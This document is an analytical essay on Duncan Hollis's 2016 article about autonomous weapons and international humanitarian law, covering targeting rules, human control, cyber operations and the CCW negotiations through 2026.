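# Duncan B. Hollis's "Setting the Stage: Autonomous Legal Reasoning in International Humanitarian Law" (2016)

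## What did Hollis set out to do?

*Setting the Stage* (2016), by Duncan B. Hollis, is a fifteen-page essay on autonomous weapons and international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Hollis, a law professor at Temple University, asks six questions about the subject and leaves most of them open. He adopts the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

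Hollis wrote the essay for a one-day workshop that he hosted at Temple in the autumn of 2015. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes respect for IHL, co-sponsored the event with Gary Brown of Marine Corps University. Hollis explained the workshop's purpose in *Autonomous Legal Reasoning*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. He wrote that cyberwar, drones and fully autonomous weapons can all operate without direct human control, and sometimes have to. Yet specialists tended to discuss each in isolation. The workshop brought together experts on all three from IHL, political science and ethics. They spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what, and the ICRC published summaries on its blog.

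Hollis posted a draft on the research repository SSRN, and Temple Law's *Autonomous Legal Reasoning* (2016) repeated his announcement on 21 January. The *Temple International and Comparative Law Journal* published the essay later that year with other short pieces from the workshop. An MIT-led project on cyberspace governance, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, paid for part of the research, and a good deal of the essay is about cyber operations.

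### The law in outline

Most of the targeting rules at issue appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a soldier facing fighters without uniforms has to judge people by their conduct. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause excessive civilian harm relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An officer who finds an enemy leader in a crowded street must weigh what killing the leader would achieve at that point in the war against the number of bystanders likely to die. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, including calling off an attack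 that turns out to be unlawful.

Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but both have long run similar reviews, according to Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The paper describes a weapon as unlawful in itself if it is indiscriminate by nature, if it is of a nature to cause combatants unnecessary suffering, or if nobody can control its harmful effects, as with a virus. Very few weapons fail these tests. Soldiers can still use a lawful weapon unlawfully, and Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, gives the example of shooting a civilian with a rifle.

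Writers on autonomous weapons usually classify them by where a human stands in relation to the "loop" of decisions that ends in firing. Hollis adopts this typology, citing Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) among other sources. With a human in the loop, the weapon uses force only on a human command, as the Predator drones of the time did. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without any human input.

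These categories are less distinct than they appear. Schmitt treats Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down incoming rockets, as an autonomous weapon under human supervision. Human Rights Watch describes an Iron Dome operator who must give the command to fire, though with almost no time to think about it. The organisation also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision is very limited. Anderson and colleagues point out that anyone who can build a nearly autonomous weapon with a human override can probably reprogram it to remove the human.

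### The debate over a ban, 2012 to 2015

Hollis joined a debate that took shape in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called on states to prohibit fully autonomous weapons by treaty before anyone had built one. They mainly argued that such weapons could not comply with distinction or proportionality, because both rules require human judgement. They added that a machine has no compassion to restrain it and that leaders may go to war more readily when they risk none of their own troops. They also saw no satisfactory way to assign responsibility for an unlawful killing, since no court can punish a robot and it seems unfair to blame a commander who could not control it.

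In April 2013, a coalition of civil society groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. The next month, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, asked for national moratoria. In November, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts certain weapons. A second meeting followed in Geneva in April 2015, a few months before the Temple workshop.

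Schmitt, who taught at the US Naval War College, replied that a ban was "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". He accused Human Rights Watch of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. He accepted that some conceivable autonomous systems might be unlawful in themselves, but said the lawfulness of most would depend on how people used them. He argued that banning them all on a guess about their future form would mean giving up systems that might harm fewer civilians than existing ones.

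Anderson and colleagues also wanted to adapt existing law, and they distinguished the reasons people gave for supporting a ban. Some supporters doubt that the technology will ever be precise enough. Some believe that only a moral agent who can answer for the decision should direct lethal force. Others accept that the weapons may be lawful but want a ban as a precaution against risks that nobody can yet measure. Much of the lawyers' reply is practical. An outside observer could hardly tell a fully autonomous weapon from a highly automated one, so states could easily evade a ban, and those that stayed out of the treaty would gain a military advantage. This is a serious objection to a treaty whose scope depends on the word "fully". It is much weaker against the view that delegating a decision to kill is wrong, because that view doesn't depend on whether a ban can be enforced.

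The idea of "meaningful human control" was a middle position between a ban and the existing law. The British organisation Article 36 put it forward in a memorandum of November 2013, and it became a major theme of the 2014 CCW meeting. Its supporters agreed that humans must keep control over the use of force, but had not settled what kind of control or how much. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the record of an expert meeting with officials from 21 states, the organisers noted broad agreement that humans should retain control, but also complaints that "meaningful" was unclear. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate". Heyns told the meeting that states should have a duty to ensure meaningful human control over each attack, and predicted that they would continue to dispute what it was.

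### Hollis's complaint

Hollis thought this debate too narrow. Its participants were asking a functional question, whether existing IHL can still function given what autonomous systems can do or may come to do. He wanted a conceptual inquiry as well. He observes that law has always been a human enterprise, in which people make the rules, follow or break them on behalf of states, and judge the result. He asks how we should think of law and legal reasoning if machines take over some of these roles, and whether we would ever class a machine's own act as human and so hold it to human conventions such as IHL.

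Like Hollis, a commentator on the 2015 talks thought lawyers were asking too narrow a question. Writing in The New Atlantis (2015), the commentator objected that legal defenders of autonomous weapons mainly asked whether the weapons broke laws whose drafters had never considered a machine making lethal decisions.

Still, the question was less neglected than Hollis suggests. At the ICRC meeting, whose report he cites throughout the essay, Peter Asaro of the New School argued that the law on precautions implicitly requires moral reasoning before every attack, and that algorithms cannot reason morally. Marco Sassòli, a Geneva law professor, maintained that every rule of IHL is addressed only to human beings. Both were making claims about the nature of the law, the inquiry Hollis found missing. It is fairer to say that such claims had come up in short talks but few lawyers had pursued them.

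Hollis makes a sharper charge in a footnote, where he writes that advocates of a ban insist "without explanation" that IHL calls for "uniquely human" behaviour, which autonomous systems can never achieve because they are not human. Neither of the two documents he cites supports the charge well.

Human Rights Watch explains its position at some length. Where fighters wear no uniform, a soldier often has to work out what a person intends, and the organisation argues that this requires understanding other people's emotions, which a machine cannot do. It gives the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children as they play with toy guns near a soldier. A human might recognise that she is afraid and the children are playing, but a machine might register one person running towards it and two armed individuals. On proportionality, Human Rights Watch argues that small changes in the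 facts can change the answer, that no programmer could anticipate every situation, and that courts and armed forces apply the test of a reasonable commander. These explanations can be doubted. The claim that only a being with emotions can read emotions in others, for example, rests on quotations from a few scholars and not on any experiment.

The charge applies even less to the ICRC report. The ICRC wrote cautiously that the judgements "appear to be uniquely human" and would seem extremely hard to program. It was summarising what speakers had told the meeting, not campaigning for a ban, and it gave reasons. One was that the sensors of the day could not tell a soldier who is out of the fight through wounds or surrender from one who is still fighting. Hollis's footnote ends with a better description from the legal scholar Vik Kanwar, who found "a series of partially coherent reasons" for treating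 the human element as indispensable.

Hollis could have said that the reasons were in dispute. Sassòli argued that targeting law requires an objective assessment of facts rather than subjective judgement, and he would have welcomed an agreed formula for proportionality, for human operators as much as for machines. The dispute continued in 2017, when Reaching Critical Will, a group that reports on UN disarmament talks, found some participants open to programming ethics into a machine and others strongly opposed.

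### Two meanings of the title

Hollis uses "autonomous legal reasoning" loosely enough to cover both the reasoning that lawyers and diplomats do about autonomous systems and the legal reasoning that an autonomous system carries out itself. He has machines in mind early on, when he asks how to conceive of legal reasoning that occurs with little or no human interaction. Later he writes that the "locale for autonomous legal reasoning" matters, and there he is thinking of people in treaty conferences and expert meetings. Near the end he includes both meanings when he speaks of law "applying to (and being applied by)" autonomous systems.

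Nearly all of the essay concerns reasoning by people. Hollis does not explain how a machine would decide whether a person is a lawful target or whether civilian harm is excessive, though the title may lead readers to expect this.

### Six questions from Aquinas

For a structure Hollis goes to the *Summa Theologiae* of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. Aquinas held that to evaluate a human act one must look at its circumstances, and he listed seven questions about them, citing Cicero: who, what, where, by what aids, why, how and when. A confessor who hears that a man has struck someone would want to know who struck the blow, with what, in what place and for what reason. Hollis treats "by what aids" as a version of "how", which leaves the six questions familiar from journalism. He applies them to IHL as follows:

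- Who is subject to IHL: only states and people, or autonomous systems too?
- What kinds of autonomous technology should it cover, and should they include cyber operations?
- Where should people discuss and develop the law, given that the choice of forum affects the result?
- When should regulation come, and when does IHL apply to an autonomous system at all?
- How should IHL regulate: by prohibition or permission, and through rules, standards or principles?
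- Why should IHL regulate these systems, in view of military necessity, humanity and the likelihood that the technology will arrive regardless?

The confessor's questions were about the circumstances of an act, while most of Hollis's are about the circumstances of a body of law and of the conversation about it. Suppose an autonomous weapon fires on a convoy. Under "who" and "where", Aquinas would ask who fired and where it happened, whereas Hollis asks whom the law binds and in which institution people should settle what the law is. There are partial exceptions. Under "when", for instance, Hollis considers whether a particular operation counts as an attack, which is a question about an act.

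The frame is of limited use in deciding whether a machine's act could ever count as human. As Hollis notes, what made an act human for Aquinas was that it was voluntary, and Aquinas discusses voluntariness before he reaches the circumstances. The questions about circumstances help to evaluate an act already taken to be voluntary, but they cannot show that it was. One can say where, when and how a landslide happened, and what it buried, without showing that it was voluntary. Deciding whether a weapon acts voluntarily would require a test of voluntariness that could apply to machines, and Hollis does not offer one.

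Hollis says his aim is to set the stage for a broader conversation about how far autonomous systems resemble human actors. He does "not propose to resolve" the larger question of whether their acts deserve to be called human. Taken that way, his frame is a checklist that would work about as well without Aquinas. It is still useful, since it leads him to topics such as the choice of forum that the ban debate had mostly passed over.

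Hollis's borrowing from Aquinas matters most for the question "why". Aquinas called this the most important circumstance, and Hollis suggests that the same may be true for IHL. But Aquinas was referring to the purpose of the person who acts, while Hollis uses "why" for the reasons to have the law regulate autonomous systems. Those reasons may well deserve first place, but Aquinas's ranking in the *Summa* is not evidence that they do.

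## Can the law of war bind a machine, and what kinds of rules could it apply?

IHL binds states and the people who fight for them, so most lawyers who write about autonomous weapons ask what duties those people have when they design or fire one. Hollis suggests that IHL could also bind the weapon itself. He recalls Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which bound the robots and not their designers.

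### Binding the machine

Hollis begins by noting that the law already treats many non-human entities as persons, including states and international organisations in international law and companies and trusts in domestic law. He adds that several actors can be responsible for the same conduct. A company can be responsible for what it did while its directors are responsible for breaching their own duties, so applying a rule to the weapon need not excuse its commander.

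He then considers how unpredictable these systems can be, since teams of programmers write millions of lines of code, no member knows the whole program, and parts of it may interact in ways that nobody tested. Hollis thinks this strengthens the case for rules that apply to the system as well as to its makers and operators. In a footnote he concedes that a machine might also interpret its own rules unpredictably. He finds this less risky as long as the law keeps regulating programmers and operators, since two levels of regulation may work better than one. He concludes only that researchers should compare the benefits and drawbacks, and that they may find that truly autonomous systems are not yet realistic enough to need such rules.

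The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks, as Hollis partly admits when he notes that humans still control companies and states. If a court fines a company, its shareholders lose money, and directors who fear for their jobs may change what it does. A weapon has no money or job to lose. An army can recall, reprogram or scrap it, but armies do that with any faulty equipment, and the state bears the cost.

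The lack of a sanction does not prove that law cannot bind a machine, because international law often binds states that nobody can punish. But a state has officials who can read a rule and decide whether to follow it. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, contrasts a parent's order to load the dishwasher with a line of code that tells a simple computer to write a zero. The child can disobey and take the consequences, but the computer cannot disobey. A targeting rule in a weapon's software is much more like the line of code. If the weapon hits an ambulance anyway, the obvious response is to ask who wrote or tested the software. On this view, "rules for the system" are largely design duties, and Hollis's two levers are not really separate, since engineers have to build the second one.

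The weapon's rule and the humans' duties would lead to different conclusions in one kind of case. Suppose the designers tested a weapon properly, the commander used it sensibly, and it still destroyed an ambulance in a way nobody could have foreseen. No human has broken a duty, but the weapon has broken its rule, so a lawyer could still call the strike unlawful. The victims would still need compensation, and a law that made states liable for whatever their weapons do would provide it without making the weapon a legal person.

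Marco Sassòli's objection, which Hollis also puts in a footnote, concerns existing law. Sassòli argued that IHL addresses only human beings and that "feasible" precautions are those feasible for the people using a machine, whatever options the machine may have. He also suggested that only humans can deliberately choose to break the rules they were given. The history of legal persons shows that lawmakers can create new subjects of law, but not that existing IHL already covers machines.

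### The case for human performance

In *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, a paper from a Harvard Law School programme on armed conflict, Lewis and Sweeney (2025) argue, in a position close to Sassòli's, that only humans can carry out a state's obligations under IHL. A state cannot act by itself, and the UN's International Law Commission, in its commentary on state responsibility, describes an act of state as the conduct of a human being or group. If a state left a task entirely to an AI system, with no human conduct behind the result, the state would not have performed its obligation, and it might also be impossible to attribute a violation to the state.

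Lewis and Sweeney's evidence comes largely from what states have said. Much of it shows only that humans cannot hand their responsibility over to machines, which Hollis could accept because he would keep the duties on humans. But in a 2024 working paper, ten states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, denied outright that IHL imposes obligations on machines. That is harder to reconcile with his view, and Lewis and Sweeney found no state that took the opposite position.

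This counts heavily against Hollis's suggestion that lawyers might simply interpret existing IHL to cover autonomous systems, but much less against his other suggestion, that states might write new rules for them. Lewis and Sweeney accept that the law took shape when states could act only through people, and that states could change it. They also mention rivers and a puma that have acquired legal status in some countries. These examples would not help Hollis much, because they concern protection for rivers and animals, whereas he needs a machine that can bear duties.

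Lewis and Sweeney then argue that the humans who carry out an obligation must exercise "cognitive agency". They must be aware of the obligation, intend in good faith to fulfil it, and make sure that someone or something performs each mental task it involves to a sufficient standard. A commander might meet this test while relying on AI to locate civilians, but not by merely rubber-stamping its output. Lewis and Sweeney concede that "cognitive agency" is not a recognised legal term, and they leave open which tasks a machine may perform. They do distinguish how well a machine performs a task from whether it fulfils the state's duty. A machine that estimated civilian harm better than any officer would not necessarily have fulfilled that duty.

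### Rules, standards and principles

Hollis's "how" question concerns the form law takes. A rule specifies in advance what to do once certain facts exist. A standard requires judging all the circumstances and, in his account, works best when applied after the event. A principle sets out broad considerations without prescribing specific conduct.

Hollis's example of a rule is the ban on perfidy, which forbids a soldier to kill, injure or capture an enemy after pretending to seek negotiations under a flag of truce. A soldier can know beforehand that this would be unlawful. Proportionality is a standard, because it requires people to balance circumstances that may become clear only later. Military necessity and humanity are principles that guide all operations.

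Hollis suggests that requiring a system to obey rules may carry less risk of unpredictable behaviour than asking it to apply a principle, though principles adapt more easily to new technology. The judgements that standards require "appear best made not by the autonomous system alone". He would involve third parties with authority to evaluate whether the system properly considered matters such as foreseeability and reasonableness.

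Hollis does not say when these third parties would step in. This matters because proportionality concerns the harm an attacker *expects*, so someone has to apply it before firing. A tribunal that reviews a strike a year later can condemn it but not prevent it. If an official must approve each strike beforehand, the weapon is no longer autonomous in Hollis's sense. The official could instead approve the weapon's general method before deployment. But then much of the weighing would happen before the circumstances were known, and a standard exists so that people can take those circumstances into account.

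### A proportionality case with invented numbers

Lewis and Sweeney divide a proportionality assessment into eight tasks:

1. gather information about civilians in the area;
2. gather information about civilian objects;
3. gather information about the military advantage and assess it;
4. consider whether the information is good enough;
5. work out the expected civilian harm;
6. judge how much harm would be excessive;
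7. compare the harm with the advantage in the light of that judgement;
8. refrain from any attack that fails the test.

In an example with invented figures, a rocket launcher stands in a yard beside a bakery. A drone's cameras show eight people in the bakery and four in the house next door. According to a blast model, each person in the bakery has a 50 per cent chance of being killed and each person in the house has a 25 per cent chance. The expected number of deaths is 8 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 5. A machine could do this calculation, and might do it better than a tired officer.

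The remaining tasks depend less on counting. The drone has watched for twenty minutes, and someone has to decide whether that is long enough. The strike would also wreck the bakery, and the attacker has to add that damage to the five deaths, although the two have no common unit. As for the military advantage, staff officers expect the strike to reduce rocket fire on a river crossing by a third, but how much that matters depends on why the army needs the crossing and how soon.

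The attacker must then decide whether five deaths and a ruined bakery are excessive for that reduction in rocket fire. Better cameras would make the figure of five more accurate but would not answer this question. Lewis and Sweeney call this decision a normative judgement and treat it as part of cognitive agency.

### Writing the law as formulas

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, set out to show that a targeting system could in theory comply with IHL. Their design has two parts. One, which could use neural networks, would list the possible attacks, predict their results and score each for military advantage and incidental harm to civilians. The other would apply explicit legal tests that people could inspect. The proportionality test divides the incidental harm (IH) by the military advantage (MA) and compares the result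 with a threshold, p:

IH / MA ≤ p

An attack that satisfies the formula counts as proportionate. Suppose the harm in the bakery case scores 5 and the advantage 10, a ratio of 0.5. The attack is lawful if the threshold p is 0.6 and unlawful if p is 0.4. If the advantage scores 20, the ratio falls to 0.25 and the attack is lawful under either threshold. The paper gives no value for p and no method for choosing one. The scores would come from a model trained on the ratings of human annotators. People would therefore still make the value judgement, but earlier, when they rated the training examples and set the threshold.

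A fixed threshold has some merit. Officials could debate it openly and apply it to every attack, whereas individual commanders may differ without anyone noticing. But fixing the threshold turns much of the standard into a rule, and the assessment omits whatever the annotators failed to consider.

A more serious weakness is that the design allows opacity in the scoring of harm and advantage, which involves most of the judgement. Kwik and colleagues reason that a less transparent model may do the scoring because IHL sets no rigid method for assessing either one. An investigator could easily check the division and still have no idea why the model gave the advantage a 10.

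The paper also contains a small error that shows how hard it is to translate law into code. Under Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who can choose between targets that offer a similar military advantage must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The formula selects the first of two targets if the advantages are similar and the first involves less harm, and *otherwise* selects the second. When the advantages differ, the treaty rule does not apply, but the formula still selects the second target, so the choice depends on the order in which the targets are listed. The mistake is easy to fix and the rest of the paper makes the intention clear, but it occurs in a rule that the authors call "relatively straightforward". The paper is a proposal, and the authors did not build or test a system.

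Similar problems arise with decision-support tools, which inform a commander's decisions but do not fire. Lewis and Sweeney cite reports that armed forces already use such tools to help identify and select targets. If a tool reports five expected deaths, the commander still has to judge whether the strike is proportionate, but if it labels the strike "proportionate", a commander with little time may accept that conclusion without making the judgment.

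### Are rules easier for a machine?

Hollis's claim that rules carry less risk than principles is plausible, but Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, gives reasons to doubt that rules are easy to apply. Laws range from narrow commands to broad requirements, and some forbid while others permit. Many depend on words such as "reasonable", whose meaning varies between communities. People can rarely apply one rule without knowing others. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing an enemy "treacherously", and lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, which few readers would guess from the text.

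Schieman mentions perfidy, Hollis's own example of a simple rule, as another case of this dependence. Additional Protocol I defines perfidy as inviting an enemy to trust in a legal protection, intending to betray that trust. Applying this definition requires knowing whom the law protects and what the attacker intended. A false flag of truce is just the clearest instance. Schieman partly supports Hollis's ranking, since he finds that rules tend to get vaguer as they become more general. Hollis's comparison between forms of law still holds, but it gives little assurance that a machine could apply the rules.

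Schieman considers the objection, against his own argument, that commanders may need only a weapon whose behaviour complies with the law, whether or not it represents any rules. He has some sympathy with this view. But he worries that a system trained on examples of lawful conduct might learn something close to the ban on targeting civilians, with unintended exceptions that its builders could not detect by inspecting the system. He adds that such systems cope badly with situations unlike their training data.

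This last point is dated, as AI systems now handle many unfamiliar problems well. The worry about hidden exceptions is harder to dismiss. Armies cannot read soldiers' minds either, but one soldier's misunderstanding usually stays with that soldier, while a software flaw could affect every copy of a weapon at once.

### Permission to use force

IHL permits some acts as well as forbidding others. Hollis observes that it allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants without requiring them to, and that it protects and empowers those who care for the wounded. He thinks lawyers who look only at prohibitions may miss other uses for autonomous systems, such as medical care on the battlefield.

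In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) see the same feature of the law as a reason for alarm. They argue that even if autonomous weapons could follow IHL better than soldiers do, some restraint would be lost, because soldiers sometimes spare people they may lawfully kill. George Orwell, for example, while fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot at a half-dressed enemy who was holding up his trousers as he ran. They fear that machines would always use all the force the law permits against every legitimate target.

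That is a prediction about what states will program. Commanders already give soldiers rules of engagement that are stricter than the law, and they could give a weapon similar limits. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument would weaken if machines learned restraint, though they see few signs that states plan to build such machines. They also accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument.

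Their deeper claim is that human dignity requires the possibility of an unscripted choice, so that neither attacker nor target has to regard a death as settled in advance. Programmed restraint would not provide this, but much ordinary warfare offers little of it either, as when an artillery crew fires at map coordinates without seeing the people there.

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh drew nearly the opposite conclusion in the same issue of the Temple journal as Hollis. His *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016) argues that the rule of law aims at impartial principles, while human beings are biased, tired and weak-willed. Programmers can work without the pressure of battle, and colleagues and interest groups can check their work for bias. MacIntosh concludes that the values behind the rule of law require people to automate it as far as possible. He imagines a government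 that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its ally would use weapons to take revenge. Autonomous weapons programmed by the outside government might be fairer and save lives. But the example assumes that the outside government is impartial.

MacIntosh recognises that his argument may depend on a mistaken picture of law. Under what he calls the rote conception, law consists of clear rules that officials apply literally. Under the deliberation conception, people argue about what ambiguous rules mean and whether they fit the case, and only parts of the law, such as parking enforcement, are suited to automation. His argument is weakest for proportionality, the judgement that most worries critics of these weapons, because it fits the deliberation conception, while the flag-of-truce rule fits the rote conception fairly well.

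He adds that even clear rules may require a robot that can deliberate, because understanding law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it. A weapon that could make that choice would be closer to the kind of subject Sassòli thought IHL addresses, but less dependable as the impartial enforcer MacIntosh wants.

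## Which systems should be regulated, when, where and why?

Hollis's other four questions are less abstract than whether law can bind a machine, and later events bear on most of them.

### Cyber operations

In 2015 the debate was almost entirely about "kinetic" systems, such as robots and missile launchers, which do harm through physical force. Hollis thought it might be a mistake to ignore cyber operations, which he expected to need increasing autonomy because they happen too fast for people to supervise. He cites Eric Messinger, who argued on the blog Just Security that removing autonomy from cyber operations would be close to banning cyberwarfare. Hollis also suggests that existing malware may already have been more autonomous than any robot.

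Hollis's example is Stuxnet, malware that infected industrial control systems around the world but delivered its payload at only one site, Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. There it ran centrifuges at speeds they could not sustain, and more than 1,000 broke. Jason Healey called it the first autonomous weapon with "an algorithm, not a human hand, pulling the trigger". Paul Walker thought it was semi-autonomous at most. Hollis refers readers to an essay by Walker in the same journal issue, but the contents list of *Temple International & Comparative Law Journal*, Volume 30, Number 1 (Spring 2016), does not include one.

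Whether Stuxnet was autonomous depends on who selected its target. In US policy, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Stuxnet's makers chose Natanz in advance, and the code searched for equipment that matched their description. Healey was right that nobody gave an order at the moment of damage, but the definition Hollis adopts requires an autonomous weapon to select targets as well as engage them. Walker therefore has the better case, and Stuxnet looks more like a homing missile. This makes it weak evidence that autonomy came first to cyberspace, though the argument from speed does not depend on it.

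Hollis also points out that the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, the source of his definition, excluded cyber systems. The directive applied to "kinetic or non-kinetic" force (Department of Defense, 2012), which would include a weapon that disables a drone with microwaves, so Hollis is not quite right that it covered only kinetic systems.

The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before fielding. A cyber weapon that chose its own targets would not need these approvals. Michael Horowitz, a contributor to the Temple symposium who by then ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, explained the exclusion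 in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). He said that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to cover them in this directive too.

Kenneth Anderson asked about the same imbalance in his symposium essay, *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems-But Not Cyber-Weapons?* It exists probably partly because people can easily picture a robot shooting someone, while states keep their cyber tools secret. Lawyers have since given the subject more attention. In 2021, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn published a book of essays, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*. AI models have also become much better at breaking into computer networks with little human help, so Hollis's expectation about cyber autonomy has held up better than his example.

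Hollis did not foresee the importance of decision-support tools, which are now central to the debate. His essay does not mention them, and a definition based on selecting and engaging targets leaves them out. The 2023 directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that only recommends targets would seem to escape its review. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

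### When does the law apply?

Many of IHL's targeting rules apply only to an "attack", which lawyers traditionally understand as an act with violent consequences: injury, death, damage or destruction. Hollis asks what happens if an autonomous system causes none of these, for example if it uses cyber means to temporarily shut down a factory or a stock exchange.

Suppose two states are at war, and one releases a program that finds the other's stock exchange and stops trading for two days. Staff then restart the servers without replacing any equipment. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013) is a study of the law of cyber warfare by independent experts, most of whom thought that a loss of function counted as damage only if repair meant replacing physical components. On that view, the program did not damage the exchange, so its use was not an attack. Hollis concludes that IHL would not constrain the operation.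 The state would not have to review the program before using it, and the principle of distinction would not stop the state from targeting civilians with it.

This goes too far, even if the majority was right about damage. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians in "military operations", a wider term than attacks. Article 48 requires the parties to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 54 forbids them to "render useless" drinking water installations and other things civilians need to survive, if the purpose is to deprive civilians of them. A program that shut down a waterworks for that purpose would break the rule even if it caused no physical damage.

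These provisions only partly close the gap. The duty of constant care is vague, and some lawyers read "operations" in Article 48 as covering only those that involve violence. A commander who had thought about the exchange's civilian users might still claim to be free to shut it down.

Hollis's argument about legal review is weaker. Article 36 covers any new "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, and it does not mention attacks. Even under the *Tallinn Manual*, a cyber operation to disrupt enemy communications can be a method of warfare without being an attack. A state bound by Article 36 would therefore have good reason to review the program.

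Not everyone accepts the majority's view of damage either. The ICRC holds that an operation designed to disable a computer or network during an armed conflict is an attack. France took a similar position in 2019, counting even a temporary and reversible loss of service, while Israel has insisted on physical damage. On the French view, shutting down the exchange would be an attack, and it would be unlawful unless the exchange was a military objective. Hollis knew that scholars disagreed about how far IHL depends on attacks. He cites Heather Harrison Dinniss for the view that IHL is not limited to attacks, but only in a footnote, and he does not weigh her argument.

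The example also has less to do with autonomy than it appears, because the legal question would be the same if a human hacker shut down the exchange. Autonomy matters more when a program spreads by itself to civilian systems that nobody chose, as Stuxnet did. If those infections damage nothing, they would not be attacks under the majority's test, however many there were.

Hollis's larger worry is that defining the law by physical effects gives states an incentive to escape the rules by building systems that avoid those effects. The concern is reasonable, but the incentive could also do some good, since a state that stops an arms factory with software instead of a bomb spares the workers inside. Hollis himself asked in the title of a 2015 essay whether there might be "A Duty to Hack".

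He adds that a single operation in peacetime might not start an armed conflict, in which case IHL would not apply at all. Sasha Radin and Jason Coats wrote their symposium essay on one version of this problem, the threshold of non-international armed conflict. Legally, a conflict between a state and an armed group normally begins only when the violence is intense enough and the group is organised enough. Courts judge organisation by factors such as a command structure and the ability to carry out coordinated operations. These tests fit a rebel army better than a dozen people with several hundred autonomous drones, who might cause intense violence with hardly any organisation.

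Operations outside IHL are still subject to ordinary criminal law, human rights law and the rules against interfering in another state's affairs. These are stricter than IHL in one respect, because peacetime law generally doesn't allow soldiers to kill enemy fighters and IHL does.

"When" also covers whether states should regulate now or later. Supporters of a ban wanted rules before armies came to depend on the weapons. Anderson and Waxman preferred to adapt existing law gradually as the technology developed. If states wait, lawyers can see what they are regulating, but armies also have time to buy weapons they will not want to give up. Hollis does not choose between these positions. States did not settle the question either, partly because of where they discussed it.

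### Why the forum matters

Hollis takes "where" to mean which institution should develop the law, and this is probably his most useful question. An institution's voting rule determines who can block a decision, and its membership and purpose affect which arguments are influential there.

Campaigners for a ban favoured a treaty conference because such a conference had produced the 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines. States that want a strong treaty can write one there without waiting for the others, but it binds only the states that join. The UN Human Rights Council could take up the issue with different participants and aims. Officials in several countries could also coordinate export controls without changing IHL. If states reach no agreement, each interprets the existing law for itself. Hollis contrasts the US standard of "appropriate" human judgement with a British policy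 against the "autonomous release of weapons".

The CCW works by consensus, which keeps the main military powers in the talks but also lets any of its 128 parties, including those powers, block a decision.

The parties created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, including one that accountability cannot pass to machines. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This allowed the group to draft the contents of an agreement while its members still disagreed about whether they wanted a treaty.

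At the September 2025 session, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), which campaigns for a ban. By August 2026, it counted more than 70 such states (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the GGE adopted a report by consensus. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the agreed elements described the systems, affirmed that IHL applies to them and required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. The elements also covered accountability and ways to reduce risk over a weapon's life. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse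 them and decide by consensus on future work.

States still disagreed widely despite the consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. It wanted a treaty to prevent "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Hollis calls this outcome, which Austria feared, "auto-interpretation". In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards.

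The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. About 100 states backed legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

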